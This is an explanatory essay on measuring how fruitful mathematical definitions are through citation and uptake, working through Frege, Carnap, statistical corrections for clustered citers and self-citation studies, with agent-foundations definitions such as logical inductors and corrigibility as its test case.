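# Citation and Uptake as Measures of Fruitful Definitions in a Small Research Community

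## What makes a definition fruitful, and why agent foundations is a hard case

A mathematical definition gives the meaning of a term using terms the reader already knows. In formal logic, it is only an abbreviation, since anyone can replace the term with the longer phrase without changing the meaning. Mathematicians still call some definitions right or natural and others pointless. They often judge a definition by its fruitfulness, which is how much it helps people state and prove further worthwhile results.

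Finding the right definition can be a research aim in itself. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, the philosopher Tappenden collects mathematicians' remarks to this effect. Harris, for instance, held that the progress of algebraic geometry shows as much in its definitions as in its theorems. Spivak wrote in a textbook that Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus, is trivial because its terms are properly defined, but still has significant consequences.

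Tappenden's most familiar example is the word "prime". Schoolchildren learn that a whole number other than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly. Another condition picks out exactly the same numbers, namely that whenever *p* divides a product *bc*, it divides *b* or *c*. The choice between the two matters only in larger number systems, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√−5 with *a* and *b* whole. There 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Apart from changes of sign, only 1 and 2 divide 2, so 2 passes the school test. But 2 fails the product condition, because it divides 6 without dividing 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5. Number theorists kept the word "prime" for numbers that meet the product condition and now call those that pass the school test "irreducible". According to Tappenden, they did this because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the product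 condition. He counts the change as an advance in knowledge, whether or not we say the word changed its meaning.

### Frege: definitions and chains of proof

In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a definition is worthless if omitting it would "leave no link missing in the chain of our proofs". Schirn, in *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions*, finds two further marks of a fruitful definition in the same book. It draws a new boundary between things instead of recombining old ones, and the conclusions people draw from it extend their knowledge. Defining gold as a yellow metal only overlaps two familiar classes. The definition of a continuous function combines familiar concepts in a more intricate way, and nobody can see in advance all that will follow from it. Frege compared the way a definition contains its conclusions to the way seeds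 contain plants, rather than the way a house contains beams.

This test conflicts with two other demands that Frege made. He wanted definitions to be eliminable, meaning that the defining phrase can replace the defined term in any sentence. He also wanted them to be conservative, meaning that adding a definition makes nothing newly provable except sentences containing the new term. Proofs can always do without a definition that meets both demands, though they get longer, so no proper definition passes a strict reading of Frege's test. The obvious repair is to require only that the definition be needed to prove sentences containing the new term, but every definition seems to pass this weaker test.

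Boddy (2021), in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*, argues that Frege gave definitions two roles. A definition can explain a concept that people already have, and it can serve as a resource inside a system of proof. On this reading, a fruitful definition fills both roles, which requires that people use it to prove sentences containing the defined term. An earlier paper, Boddy's *Frege's unification*, works this out for the concept of number. Frege's 1884 book analyzes what numbers are in purely logical terms. His later *Grundgesetze* treats the defined word as a new sign and derives the familiar laws of cardinal number from the definition. Those derivations are needed to show that the theorems are truths about the objects that the analysis picks out as numbers.

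Schirn and Boddy disagree about how long Frege kept the idea. Schirn thinks Frege abandoned it, since by 1903 he was writing that a definition's only use in mathematics is to gather a complex content into a short sign. Boddy grants that the word "fruitful" disappears from the later writings but finds the same requirement in a text of 1914, where Frege compares idle definitions to stucco ornaments on a building. On either reading, one tests whether a definition is fruitful by removing it and checking which proofs fail. But a definition can lead to a long and careful chain of proofs in a system that turns out to be unsound, as happened to Frege when Russell's paradox revealed a contradiction in the *Grundgesetze* system.

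### Carnap and the goals of inquiry

In the mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap discussed fruitfulness as part of explication, the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. Brun's (2015) *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* illustrates this with one of Carnap's standard cases, in which biologists replaced the everyday concept *fish* with *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. Carnap asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, more exact, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. He considered a concept fruitful if it is useful for formulating many universal statements, which are laws for empirical concepts and theorems for logical ones. Temperature is fruitful in this sense because it occurs in so many physical laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement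 to its article on Carnap, adds that he treated fruitfulness as a matter of degree, so a new concept is always judged by whether it is more fruitful than the one it replaces.

A count of statements alone is too easy to inflate. Tappenden points out that any theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them as trivial as the step from "A" to "A and A". The consequences have to be significant, and his benchmark is whether they help answer a "why?" question that mathematicians actually have. Carnap's "many" therefore has to mean many significant statements, and somebody has to judge which statements are significant before counting them.

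Another objection is that universal statements are the wrong target for much of inquiry. Philip Kitcher argued that Carnap's standard does not suit parts of physics and suits biology and the human sciences even less, and he proposed answers to significant questions as the measure. A more recent proposal, the Relevant-Goals Account, is similar in spirit but does not claim that inquiry itself has aims. It holds that a new concept is fruitful insofar as replacing the old one with it would, through the ordinary course of inquiry, bring progress towards the relevant theoretical goals, which are those of whoever makes the replacement.

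The 2006 redefinition of "planet" illustrates what makes a definition fruitful. The International Astronomical Union had two candidates. Both required a planet to orbit the sun and to be large enough for its own gravity to have made it round, and one also required it to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris. The Union wanted clear nomenclature, which both definitions provided about equally well. It also wanted a classification that reflected what astronomers understood about the solar system, and the extra requirement helped with this. The astronomer Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight bodies from Mercury to Neptune, but only 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. That gap reflects a real difference in how the bodies formed, so the definition with the extra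 requirement was more fruitful for the Union's purposes.

Two features of the Relevant-Goals Account matter a good deal for a small field. First, the phrase "through the ordinary course of inquiry" excludes lucky accidents, such as a bad definition that happens to inspire someone to look at a problem afresh. Such a definition could lead to much later work and still not count as fruitful. Second, the people who propose a definition largely choose the goals it is measured against. Their choice is limited, because achieving a theoretical goal must improve some theory, for instance in scope or explanatory power. But a definition can serve its makers' goals very well while outsiders reasonably doubt that the goals are worth pursuing.

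### Uptake as a stand-in

Frege's test, Carnap's test and the Relevant-Goals Account do not mention citations. Applying any of them requires reading the later work and understanding what the definition contributes to it. Uptake, meaning any later use of a definition by anyone, with or without a citation, is far easier to observe, and citations are the easiest part of it to count. Anyone who infers fruitfulness from uptake must justify doing so.

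Mathematicians have little time and many definitions to choose from, so if people who don't know one another and work on different problems keep using the same definition, the most likely explanation is that it helps. This argument seems right, but its strength depends mostly on those people being strangers who work on different problems.

The Legendre symbol shows the argument at its best. For an odd prime *p*, the symbol (*n*/*p*) is 1 if *n* leaves the same remainder as some perfect square on division by *p*, −1 if it does not, and 0 if *p* divides *n*. It looks like a trick for hiding three cases behind one sign. Its original service was to put the law of quadratic reciprocity, which links the question whether *p* is a square relative to *q* with the question whether *q* is a square relative to *p*, into one line:

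(*p*/*q*)(*q*/*p*) = (−1)^((*p*−1)(*q*−1)/4), for distinct odd primes *p* and *q*.

Dirichlet then used a slight generalisation of the symbol to cut Gauss's first proof of the law from eight cases to two. The wider effort to reformulate and generalise the law took nearly two centuries, counting from Euler, who conjectured it decades before Gauss proved it. That effort led to Artin reciprocity, a much broader law in which the old symbol appears as a special case. Tappenden judges the symbol natural on the basis of this mathematics. He also notes that the work connected fields as far apart as quadratic forms and complex analysis, and that mathematicians of many backgrounds and specialities accept the resulting theories as the explanation of the original law. Baldwin (2018), in *On the Nature of Definition*, concludes that the significance of a technical definition becomes clear from its role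 in a wider theory.

Even a record this strong does not yield a single score. Coumans and Consoli (2023), in *Definitions in practice*, report the philosopher Yap's comparison of the Legendre symbol with the modulus relation, which holds between numbers that leave the same remainder. Yap found the symbol highly fruitful for proving reciprocity and the modulus relation more generally applicable. Coumans and Consoli also interviewed thirteen research mathematicians about how they make definitions and concluded that social and contingent factors shape definitions alongside mathematical ones. Thirteen interviews cannot show how strong those factors are, and they covered how people make definitions, not how others adopt them. Still, if social factors affect how people write a definition, they probably also affect whether others adopt it.

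### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical definitions of ideal reasoning, decision and agency. It began largely outside universities, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The motive was the safety of very capable AI systems. Researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could argue rigorously about such systems without first defining exactly what it means to reason well, for example about mathematics too hard to settle by calculation, or about a world that contains the reasoner and copies of it. In Carnap's terms, this is a programme of explication, an attempt to replace loose concepts such as "agent" with exact ones.

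The people who do this work are MIRI's present and former researchers, independent researchers living on grants, and some academics and staff of other organisations. They publish conference and journal papers, but also preprints and technical reports, and a great deal of the discussion takes place on two connected websites. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend; it restricts who may post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Five definitions from this literature will serve as the cases:

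- A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has settled them, in such a way that no feasible betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk.
- A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the same device.
- FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating; it reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.
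- Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that does not resist its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down.
- A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

Logical inductors, reflective oracles and FairBot came with theorems, so Frege's question applies to them almost unchanged. Corrigibility and mesa-optimizers are closer to *piscis*. People use these terms mostly to sort systems and frame questions, so the Relevant-Goals Account is a better guide to their fruitfulness.

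Agent foundations is a hard case because few outsiders use its definitions. Mathematicians have had two centuries to use the Legendre symbol, in a dozen branches of mathematics, while these definitions date from the 2010s. Much of the work that uses them comes from their authors, the authors' colleagues and co-authors, researchers supported by the same funders, and posts on the same two forums. This pattern is equally compatible with excellent definitions, since the first people able to use a new technical idea are usually those who helped make it or worked closely with them, and with definitions that persist because a small group shares goals, habits and funding. Later work from a few connected groups is therefore hard to interpret as evidence that a definition is fruitful.

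## What repeated use shows when the users are connected

A researcher who builds on a definition has usually decided that it is worth learning. People who cannot judge the mathematics themselves can treat that decision as evidence of the definition's value, much as a patient might count how many doctors recommend a treatment. The evidence is weaker if the researcher would readily have adopted a poor definition, or if other people's decisions influenced the researcher's own.

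### Five judgements or one

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is the probability that a researcher adopts a definition if it is fruitful, divided by the probability that they adopt it if it is not. Fruitfulness comes in degrees, but treating it as yes-or-no simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose researchers adopt 40% of the fruitful definitions they examine and 20% of the others. The ratio is then 2, so each adoption doubles the odds that the definition is fruitful. After one adoption, a reader who began with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) should move to odds of 1 to 2 (33%).

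If five researchers examine the definition independently and all adopt it, their ratios multiply to 2⁵ = 32, which raises the same reader's odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. But if one researcher examines it and the other four follow her judgement, the five adoptions together multiply the odds by only 2.

The rule behind both results is easiest to see with two researchers. Let *A* and *B* stand for their adopting the definition and *F* for its being fruitful. Then

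P(*A*, *B* | *F*) / P(*A*, *B* | not *F*) = [P(*A* | *F*) / P(*A* | not *F*)] × [P(*B* | *A*, *F*) / P(*B* | *A*, not *F*)].

The last bracket is the evidence the follower adds. It equals 1 whenever she is as likely to follow a bad choice as a good one, even if she does not always follow. A student who takes up 80% of her supervisor's definitions, good or bad, adds no evidence. If she takes up 60% of the fruitful ones and 40% of the others, she adds a factor of 1.5. So the relevant kind of independence is conditional on the definition's quality. Two good mathematicians working apart will agree more often than chance because both respond to quality, and this is why their agreement is valuable as testimony.

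The philosopher Alvin Goldman relied on such a principle in criticising the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. The principle can fail, for example, when followers choose well whom to follow. If a student looks into several researchers' track records before trusting one, her choice is some evidence about that researcher, and so about the definition, even if she never checked the definition itself.

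Coady uses the economics of information cascades to explain what is true in Goldman's principle. Suppose that researchers decide in turn whether to adopt a definition that starts at even odds. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Each also forms a private impression, which doubles the odds if it is favourable and halves them if it is not. If the resulting odds are even, the researcher follows that impression. If the first two have favourable impressions, they both adopt the definition. The third then starts at odds of 4 to 1. An unfavourable impression would only lower them to 2 to 1, so she adopts the definition whatever her impression. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred adoptions then provide no more evidence than the first two, although nobody has been lazy or dishonest.

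People who considered the definition and did not use it are also evidence. With the same figures, each of them multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Five independent adopters alone multiply the odds by 32, but adding five independent decliners reduces that factor to about 7.6. People seldom publish a paper to say they did not need a definition, so a citation count includes only the adopters.

### Counting works that come in groups

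Most research groups lie somewhere between five strangers and one leader with four followers. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble one another. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction. Such a trial needs more patients than an ordinary one by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, the design effect, where *m* is the number of patients in each group and *r* is the correlation within groups. At *r* = 0 the members of a group are statistically independent, and at *r* = 1 they are all identical. It follows that *n* patients in groups of *m* carry as much information as

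*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent patients. For definitions, *n* is the number of works that take the definition up, *m* is the number from each group, and *r* measures how far the judgements within a group go wrong together. If 40 works come from four groups of ten and *r* is 0.3, they count as 40/3.7, or about 10.8.

More work from the same groups soon adds little. If the four groups wrote 100 papers each, the 400 papers would count as about 13.0. If they instead stayed at ten papers each and a fifth group wrote ten more, the 50 papers would count as 13.5. Ten papers from a new group would therefore raise the count more than 360 extra papers from the original four. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for sources with correlated errors and found that the limits tend to be "remarkably low".

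Real groups differ in size, and one of them usually consists of the definition's originators. The effective number of groups is a common summary that accounts for these differences, and it equals one divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. Suppose that 20 of the 40 works come from the originators, 10 and 6 from two other groups, and one each from four authors with no connection to anyone else. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and four times 0.025. Their squares add up to 0.3375, so the effective number of groups is 1/0.3375, or about 3.

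This is the design-effect calculation with *r* set to 1. Rutterford and colleagues also give a version for unequal groups, which makes the effective number of works *n*² divided by the sum of *mᵢ*(1 + (*mᵢ* − 1)*r*) over all groups, where *mᵢ* is the size of each group. The results for both examples are:

| Correlation within groups (*r*) | Four groups of ten | Groups of 20, 10 and 6, and four single authors |
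|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 17.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 |

Putting the average group size into the simpler formula is a mistake. For the unequal groups at *r* = 0.3, it would give 16.6, about twice the right figure.

The effective number of groups shows how concentrated a citation count is, and a low value means that the count mostly reflects a few groups. It is also easy to misread as the number of separate judgements. The 40 works in the unequal example come from three groups and four individuals. If the members of each group share one judgement, counting each source once gives seven judgements. The effective number is only 3 because it weights every work equally, so the originators' twenty repetitions dominate the result.

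The likelihood calculation can use an effective count instead of the number of adopters. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives each independent expert full weight, while perfectly correlated experts share the weight of one. When experts are equally but not perfectly correlated, their total weight is the same as in the design-effect formula. Applying these weights to adoptions is only an approximation. With *r* = 0.3, five adopters count as 2.3 and multiply the odds by about 4.8, whereas five strangers multiply them by 32 and one researcher with four followers by 2.

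### Where the correlation would come from

All of this depends on *r*, which nobody seems to have measured for mathematical definitions. Measuring it requires cases where the right answer is known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used such cases to measure *r* for nine AI language models. The models judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took the majority label as correct and correlated the models' errors. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

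Doing the same for agent foundations would require many definitions whose fruitfulness is already settled and a record of which groups took up each one. The history of mathematics could supply settled cases, but not ones that these groups had judged before their fruitfulness was known.

The design-effect formula also assumes that every pair within a group is equally correlated. In Kohli's panel, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that does not need this assumption gave almost the same answer. The assumption may matter more in other panels. For another panel of ten AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an effective size of 3.5 by the formula and 6.7 by a different measure of how varied the errors were, which suggests that the judges shared more than one source of error.

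A more serious assumption is that different groups are independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports on a panel of 21 AI judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. These figures don't show what the correlation would be for human researchers, but separate research groups can also share a source of error, such as a funder, a forum or a group of teachers. In the example of four groups of ten, a correlation of just 0.1 between groups would cut the effective number of works from 10.8 to 6.

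When no good estimate of the correlation exists, Rutterford and colleagues suggest making an educated guess from published values for similar cases, comparing designs in ways that do not need it, or running a pilot. A pilot is not possible for citation counts, and there are no similar cases, so this report gives a range. For the unequal groups, values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 mean that the 40 works count as between 6 and 18.

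The likelihood ratio of a single adoption matters even more than the exact value of *r*. If each of 10.8 effective adoptions doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by about 1,800. If each raised the odds by only a tenth, the combined factor would be 2.8.

### Why authors cite

Sociologists of science have two main explanations of why scientists cite earlier work. Robert Merton held that they do it to acknowledge intellectual debts. On this view, a citation is good evidence that the cited work contributed something, though the contribution may be small and the project it helped may produce nothing useful.

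In 1977 Nigel Gilbert argued instead that authors use references to persuade, citing work their readers already respect to make their own results look valid, new and important. White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, quotes Gilbert's remark that such an author is also "implicitly displaying an allegiance to a particular section of the scientific community". Later constructivists, who explain scientific knowledge largely by social processes, took this further. According to their critics, they hold that authors routinely cite famous names to borrow some of their standing, and acquaintances and powerful people in the hope of favours.

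The two views give citations very different weights as evidence. Suppose the introduction to a paper on AI safety cites the definition of corrigibility. If the author is acknowledging an influence, the definition shaped the paper and the likelihood ratio is well above 1. If the author is showing readers which research tradition the paper belongs to, the citation would probably have appeared whether or not the definition was any good, and the ratio is close to 1. Such a citation still shows that the definition has standing among the expected readers, but that is a fact about the group rather than about the quality of the definition.

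In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 corresponding authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations in the respondents' own papers. Respondents reported that 54% of these citations had little or no influence on them. At that rate, only about 18 of 40 citing works would have been influenced more than a little by the cited work, before any correction for groups. Respondents can misremember, and some may not like to admit how much they borrowed. Still, the result suggests that both views are partly right, and a single citation can easily serve both purposes.

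Citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence as citations to less cited papers. So fame does not simply attract empty citations, though a strict persuasion view might predict that it would. This finding is of little help in judging a definition that has only a few dozen citations.

### Whether to discount insiders

An insider citation comes from someone who has co-authored work with the definition's authors or shares their employer, funder or forum. Evaluators often exclude self-citations, the narrowest kind, and could exclude all insider citations in the same way.

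There is a good case against discounting citations by insiders. They are usually the first people able to use a new definition, and they are best placed to see where it helps and where it fails. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2023), in *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?*, compared the abstracts of citing and cited articles in 15.7 million pairs. The abstracts were most similar when authors cited themselves, less so when they cited former collaborators, and least so when they cited anyone else. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière take this to mean that self-citations are more relevant than others. Some of the similarity may only reflect people reusing their own vocabulary, but if most self-citations were padding, one would expect the opposite pattern.

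New fields also begin small, so a rule that excluded use by insiders would give almost every new definition a score near zero for its first years, whatever its quality. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found that self-citations make up the largest share of the citations researchers receive early in their careers, when few others know their work.

The validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote it. If a colleague of the definition's authors proves a theorem and the proof fails without the definition, the definition has passed Frege's test. Group sizes and correlations matter to readers who rely only on the fact that somebody adopted the definition, but a reader who has worked through the proof does not need to correct for where its author works. The proof does not settle whether the theorem was worth proving, and people who share goals tend to share opinions about that.

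The argument for discounting insiders' papers is that insiders would probably have written them anyway. Authors have spent years on their definition, know it better than any rival, and have often told funders that they will develop it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they write another paper with it if it is fruitful, and a 90% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so twenty such papers multiply the odds that the definition is fruitful by about 3, even if we wrongly treat them as independent. Suppose also that a stranger in another field has a 2% chance of using the definition if it is fruitful, and a 0.2% chance if it is not. A single use by that stranger multiplies the odds by 10. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones will probably show the same pattern, because strangers have little reason to use a definition that does not help them.

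Discounting the originators also loses less information than it seems to. In the example with unequal groups, dropping their twenty works halves the count but lowers the effective number of groups only from 2.96 to 2.86. Insiders who cite themselves heavily seem to choose those citations less well. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found that the similarity between citing and cited abstracts fell sharply as authors devoted a larger share of their references to their own work.

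On balance, the case for discounting insiders' use is better if one only counts uses. But insiders can still provide strong evidence when they abandon a definition, even though the ratio for their continued use is low. With the same invented figures, an author stops using a fruitful definition 5% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, so stopping halves the odds that the definition is fruitful. If a stranger never uses it, the odds fall by less than 2%. The most useful evidence is therefore whether insiders drop a definition once they know it well and whether outsiders ever pick it up.

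### Outsiders make mistakes too

Outsiders can also be biased. In an experiment within their survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that showing respondents a paper's low citation count lowered their opinion of its quality. They also found that researchers read papers more superficially when they thought poorly of them. A definition that few people have cited is therefore less likely to get the careful reading that might lead to its use. Merton had described the wider pattern, now called the Matthew effect, in which people of high status get more recognition than others for work of similar quality.

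Venue probably has a similar effect. A logician who follows the journals is unlikely to see a definition in a technical report or a forum post, and may trust it less if they do. Vocabulary is another barrier. Names like "FairBot" and "mesa-optimizer" mean nothing to most academics, who may already have a related idea under another name and see no reason to cite the new one.

The history of groupoids shows how such barriers can affect even a definition with eminent supporters. A group, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, is a collection of reversible operations any two of which can follow one another, such as the rotations of a wheel. In a groupoid, one operation can follow another only if it starts where the other ended. The mathematician Ronald Brown illustrates the difference with car journeys. Round trips from Bangor, Wales, form a group because a driver can make any two in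 succession. Trips between any two cities form a groupoid because a trip from London to Birmingham can only follow one that ends in London.

H. Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926. According to a philosophical study, *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation*, their supporters in the 1980s and 1990s still felt the need to write three articles and build two websites to promote them. The Fields Medalist Alain Connes complained that mathematicians liked to despise groupoids, "probably because of the pejorative suffix oid". Most of the opposition was simple reluctance to use groupoids, and some came in anonymous referees' reports on grant proposals.

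One explicit criticism was that a groupoid whose points are all connected amounts to a group plus a trivial extra part, so groupoids add nothing of substance. Brown and the geometer Alan Weinstein replied that finite vector spaces are just as easy to classify and nobody thinks them unimportant. They added that groupoids become much richer with geometric structure. The study's author had never come across an answer to this. Groupoids also do some things groups cannot. Van Kampen's theorem lets topologists work out the loops in a space from the loops in overlapping pieces of it. The group version fails on a circle cut into two overlapping arcs, because the arcs overlap in two separate places and it allows only one starting point. The groupoid version allows a starting point in each place and gives the right result.

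Even so, the outsiders were not simply prejudiced, because many mathematicians judge a new theory by whether it solves old problems, and groupoids had no clear success of that kind. But the supporters of groupoids came from several fields, including algebraic geometry, topology and mathematical physics, which is much better evidence than the same number of supporters from one institute. Neglect by outsiders is weak evidence against a definition, but a neglected definition is not necessarily a good one.

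The correction for connected groups also applies to outsiders who have not used a definition. If a thousand logicians have not used reflective oracles, most have probably never heard of them, and many of the rest may have been put off by the same unfamiliar name or the lack of a journal publication. With a correlation of 0.3 among them, their non-use would count as little more than three independent decisions. Leaving insiders out of a count removes people inclined to favour the definition, but gives more weight to people who favour what is already well known and well placed. Counting insiders and outsiders in separate columns at least lets a reader see which of these biases is affecting the result.

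## Studies of self-citation and citation among collaborators

Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications and citations, have measured the effect of personal ties in samples of thousands to millions of papers. Ioannidis (2014), in *A generalized view of self-citation*, names four kinds of self-citation. In direct self-citation, an author cites their own earlier paper. In co-author self-citation, someone else who helped write that paper cites it in separate work. In collaborative self-citation, the paper is cited by people who work with the author but had no part in writing it. In coercive induced self-citation, someone with power over a manuscript, such as a referee or a journal editor, presses its authors to cite particular work.

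Citation databases record authors far more reliably than they record shared employers, funders or forums, so the large studies mostly measure co-authorship and miss many other citations between insiders.

### How often researchers cite their collaborators

Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, analysed over 2.6 million papers and 50 million references from more than fifty years of research. They chose eight specialties and sorted each paper's references by how close the citing authors were to the cited ones. A reference was a self-citation if the two papers shared an author, level 1 if a citing author had written with a cited author within two years of the citing paper, and level 2 if only a shared co-author linked them. All other references were "distant".

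Self-citations made up about 20% of references in the natural and medical sciences and about 10% in the social sciences and history, and these shares hardly changed over time. Citations to co-authors varied far more, from common in astronomy and atmospheric science to almost absent in history, sociology and economics, where people seldom wrote together.

Someone with many co-authors will cite some of them by chance. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues calculated a propensity, which is the number of cited authors found at a given level divided by the number expected if the paper had picked its references at random from the specialty. The averages for 1986–95 were:

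| Specialty | Co-authors (level 1) | Co-authors of co-authors (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 155 | 15.9 |
| Neurology | 96 | 13.5 |
| Economics | 74 | 11.2 |
| Astronomy | 65 | 8.7 |
| Atmospheric science | 54 | 7.9 |
| Organic chemistry | 46 | 6.9 |
| Sociology | 35 | 3.2 |
| History | 20 | 1.1 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that, apart from self-citation, researchers have little tendency to cite people near them. This conclusion fits the level 2 figures better than the level 1 figures. Even a propensity of 155 is not evidence of favouritism, because nobody chooses references at random from the whole of biochemistry. People tend to work on the same problems as their co-authors, and they cite work on those problems. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a large specialty containing many groups on separate topics will tend to have high propensities. It would be better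 to compare how often researchers cite their collaborators with how often they cite others who work on the same topic.

They also found very little correlation between a paper's tendency to cite its own authors and its tendency to cite their co-authors. But papers that favoured co-authors also tended to favour co-authors of co-authors, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.40 depending on the specialty. A low rate of self-citation therefore doesn't show that a paper's other references come from outside its authors' network of collaborators.

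Later studies that traced longer chains of co-authors found the same concentration. In *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance*, Schulz, Uzzi and colleagues (2018) built a network of 4.26 million authors for 2010. Papers that cited an author were on average 2.5 co-authorship links away from that author, compared with 5.7 for papers in general. For authors who had received at least 1,000 citations in the previous decade, the probability that a new paper cited their earlier work was about 0.9 if the paper was their own and about 0.1 if it was by a former co-author. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) also found that most citations in its data came from within three links.

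These are averages over very large populations. Wallace and colleagues mention one earlier study of a group closer in size to agent foundations, in which White, Wellman and Nazer combined a survey with citation records for 16 researchers. Collaboration was somewhat associated with citation, but social ties had no strong or reliable link to citation. Sixteen people are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that colleagues in a small group cite one another out of friendship.

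The propensity measure does not work in a field this small. Suppose a field has 40 people and ten of them are recent co-authors of the same researcher. If she chose references at random, about a quarter would go to co-authors, so her propensity could not exceed about 4 even if she cited only them. That 4 could not be meaningfully compared with the 155 for biochemistry.

Level 2 is worse still. Wan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *The x-index*, found that computer scientists in 2018 had about seven recent co-authors each. If each of those seven had six other co-authors, up to 49 people would be within two links. Many of those 49 would be duplicates, but in a field of a few dozen people who write together regularly, hardly anyone would be left to count as distant.

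### Dropping self-citations

The simplest correction is to leave self-citations out. If *C* is the number of citations a work has received and *S* is the number of those citations from works that share an author with it, the corrected count is *C* − *S* and the self-citation rate is *S*/*C*. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, distinguish the self-citation rate from the self-reference rate, which is the share of an author's references that point to their earlier work.

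An author's self-reference rate and self-citation rate can differ greatly. Suppose she writes ten papers with 50 references each, five of them to her own earlier work. Her self-reference rate is 50/500, or 10%. If other people cite that earlier work 450 times, her self-citation rate is also 10%, but if they cite it only ten times, her self-citation rate is 50/60, or 83%. Baccini and Petrovich consider the self-citation rate better at revealing strategic behaviour, because authors can hide self-references in a long reference list but have much less control over how often others cite them. But because the self-citation rate depends on citations from others, a high rate may only mean that few people have noticed the work yet.

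In the earlier example of 40 works, 20 came from a definition's originators, ten and six from two other groups, and one each from four unconnected authors. Dropping self-citations leaves 20 works, of which 16 still come from two groups. If the group that produced ten works is in the same department as the originators, all ten still count in full. The correction also depends on how many people signed the original paper. If it had one author, his colleagues' later papers still count, but if he had listed those colleagues as co-authors, the same papers would be excluded.

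Removing self-citations does not remove their effects either. *Does self-citation pay?* (Fowler and Aksnes, 2007) found that authors who cite themselves go on to receive more citations from others, apparently because self-citation makes the earlier work more visible. Frequent self-citation carried no penalty, although the benefit shrank beyond a certain point. Some of this association could have another cause, since an author with a promising idea will keep working on it while other people take it up. But if each self-citation in the example drew even half a citation from someone else on average, the originators' 20 works would have produced ten of the 20 that remain. Readers of a small literature keep meeting the same definitions in follow-up papers, so this effect could well be larger there.

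Dropping self-citations also discards the originators' own theorems, however important they are.

### Weighting citations by distance

A less drastic method gives each citation a weight that depends on how many co-authorship links separate the citing authors from the cited ones. The distance is 0 if the two papers share an author, 1 if a citing author has written with a cited author, and infinite if no chain of co-authors connects them.

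Bras-Amorós, Domingo-Ferrer and Torra (2011), in *A bibliometric index based on the collaboration distance*, proposed the *c*-index. In its usual form, an author has a *c*-index of *c* if *c* of their citations come from a distance of at least *c* and the rest from a distance of at most *c*. Wan and colleagues give the example of an author with ten citations, at distances 12, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Five of them come from a distance of 5 or more, but fewer than six come from 6 or more, so the index is 5. The general formula sorts the distances from largest to smallest and takes

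*c* = max over *v* of min(*αv*, *dᵥ*),

where *dᵥ* is the *v*th distance in the list and *α* is 1 in the usual form. An earlier version, *A Bibliometric Index Based on Collaboration Distances* (2010), recommended *α* = 1/4 to allow for the short chains that connect most scientists. With that setting the same author scores 2.

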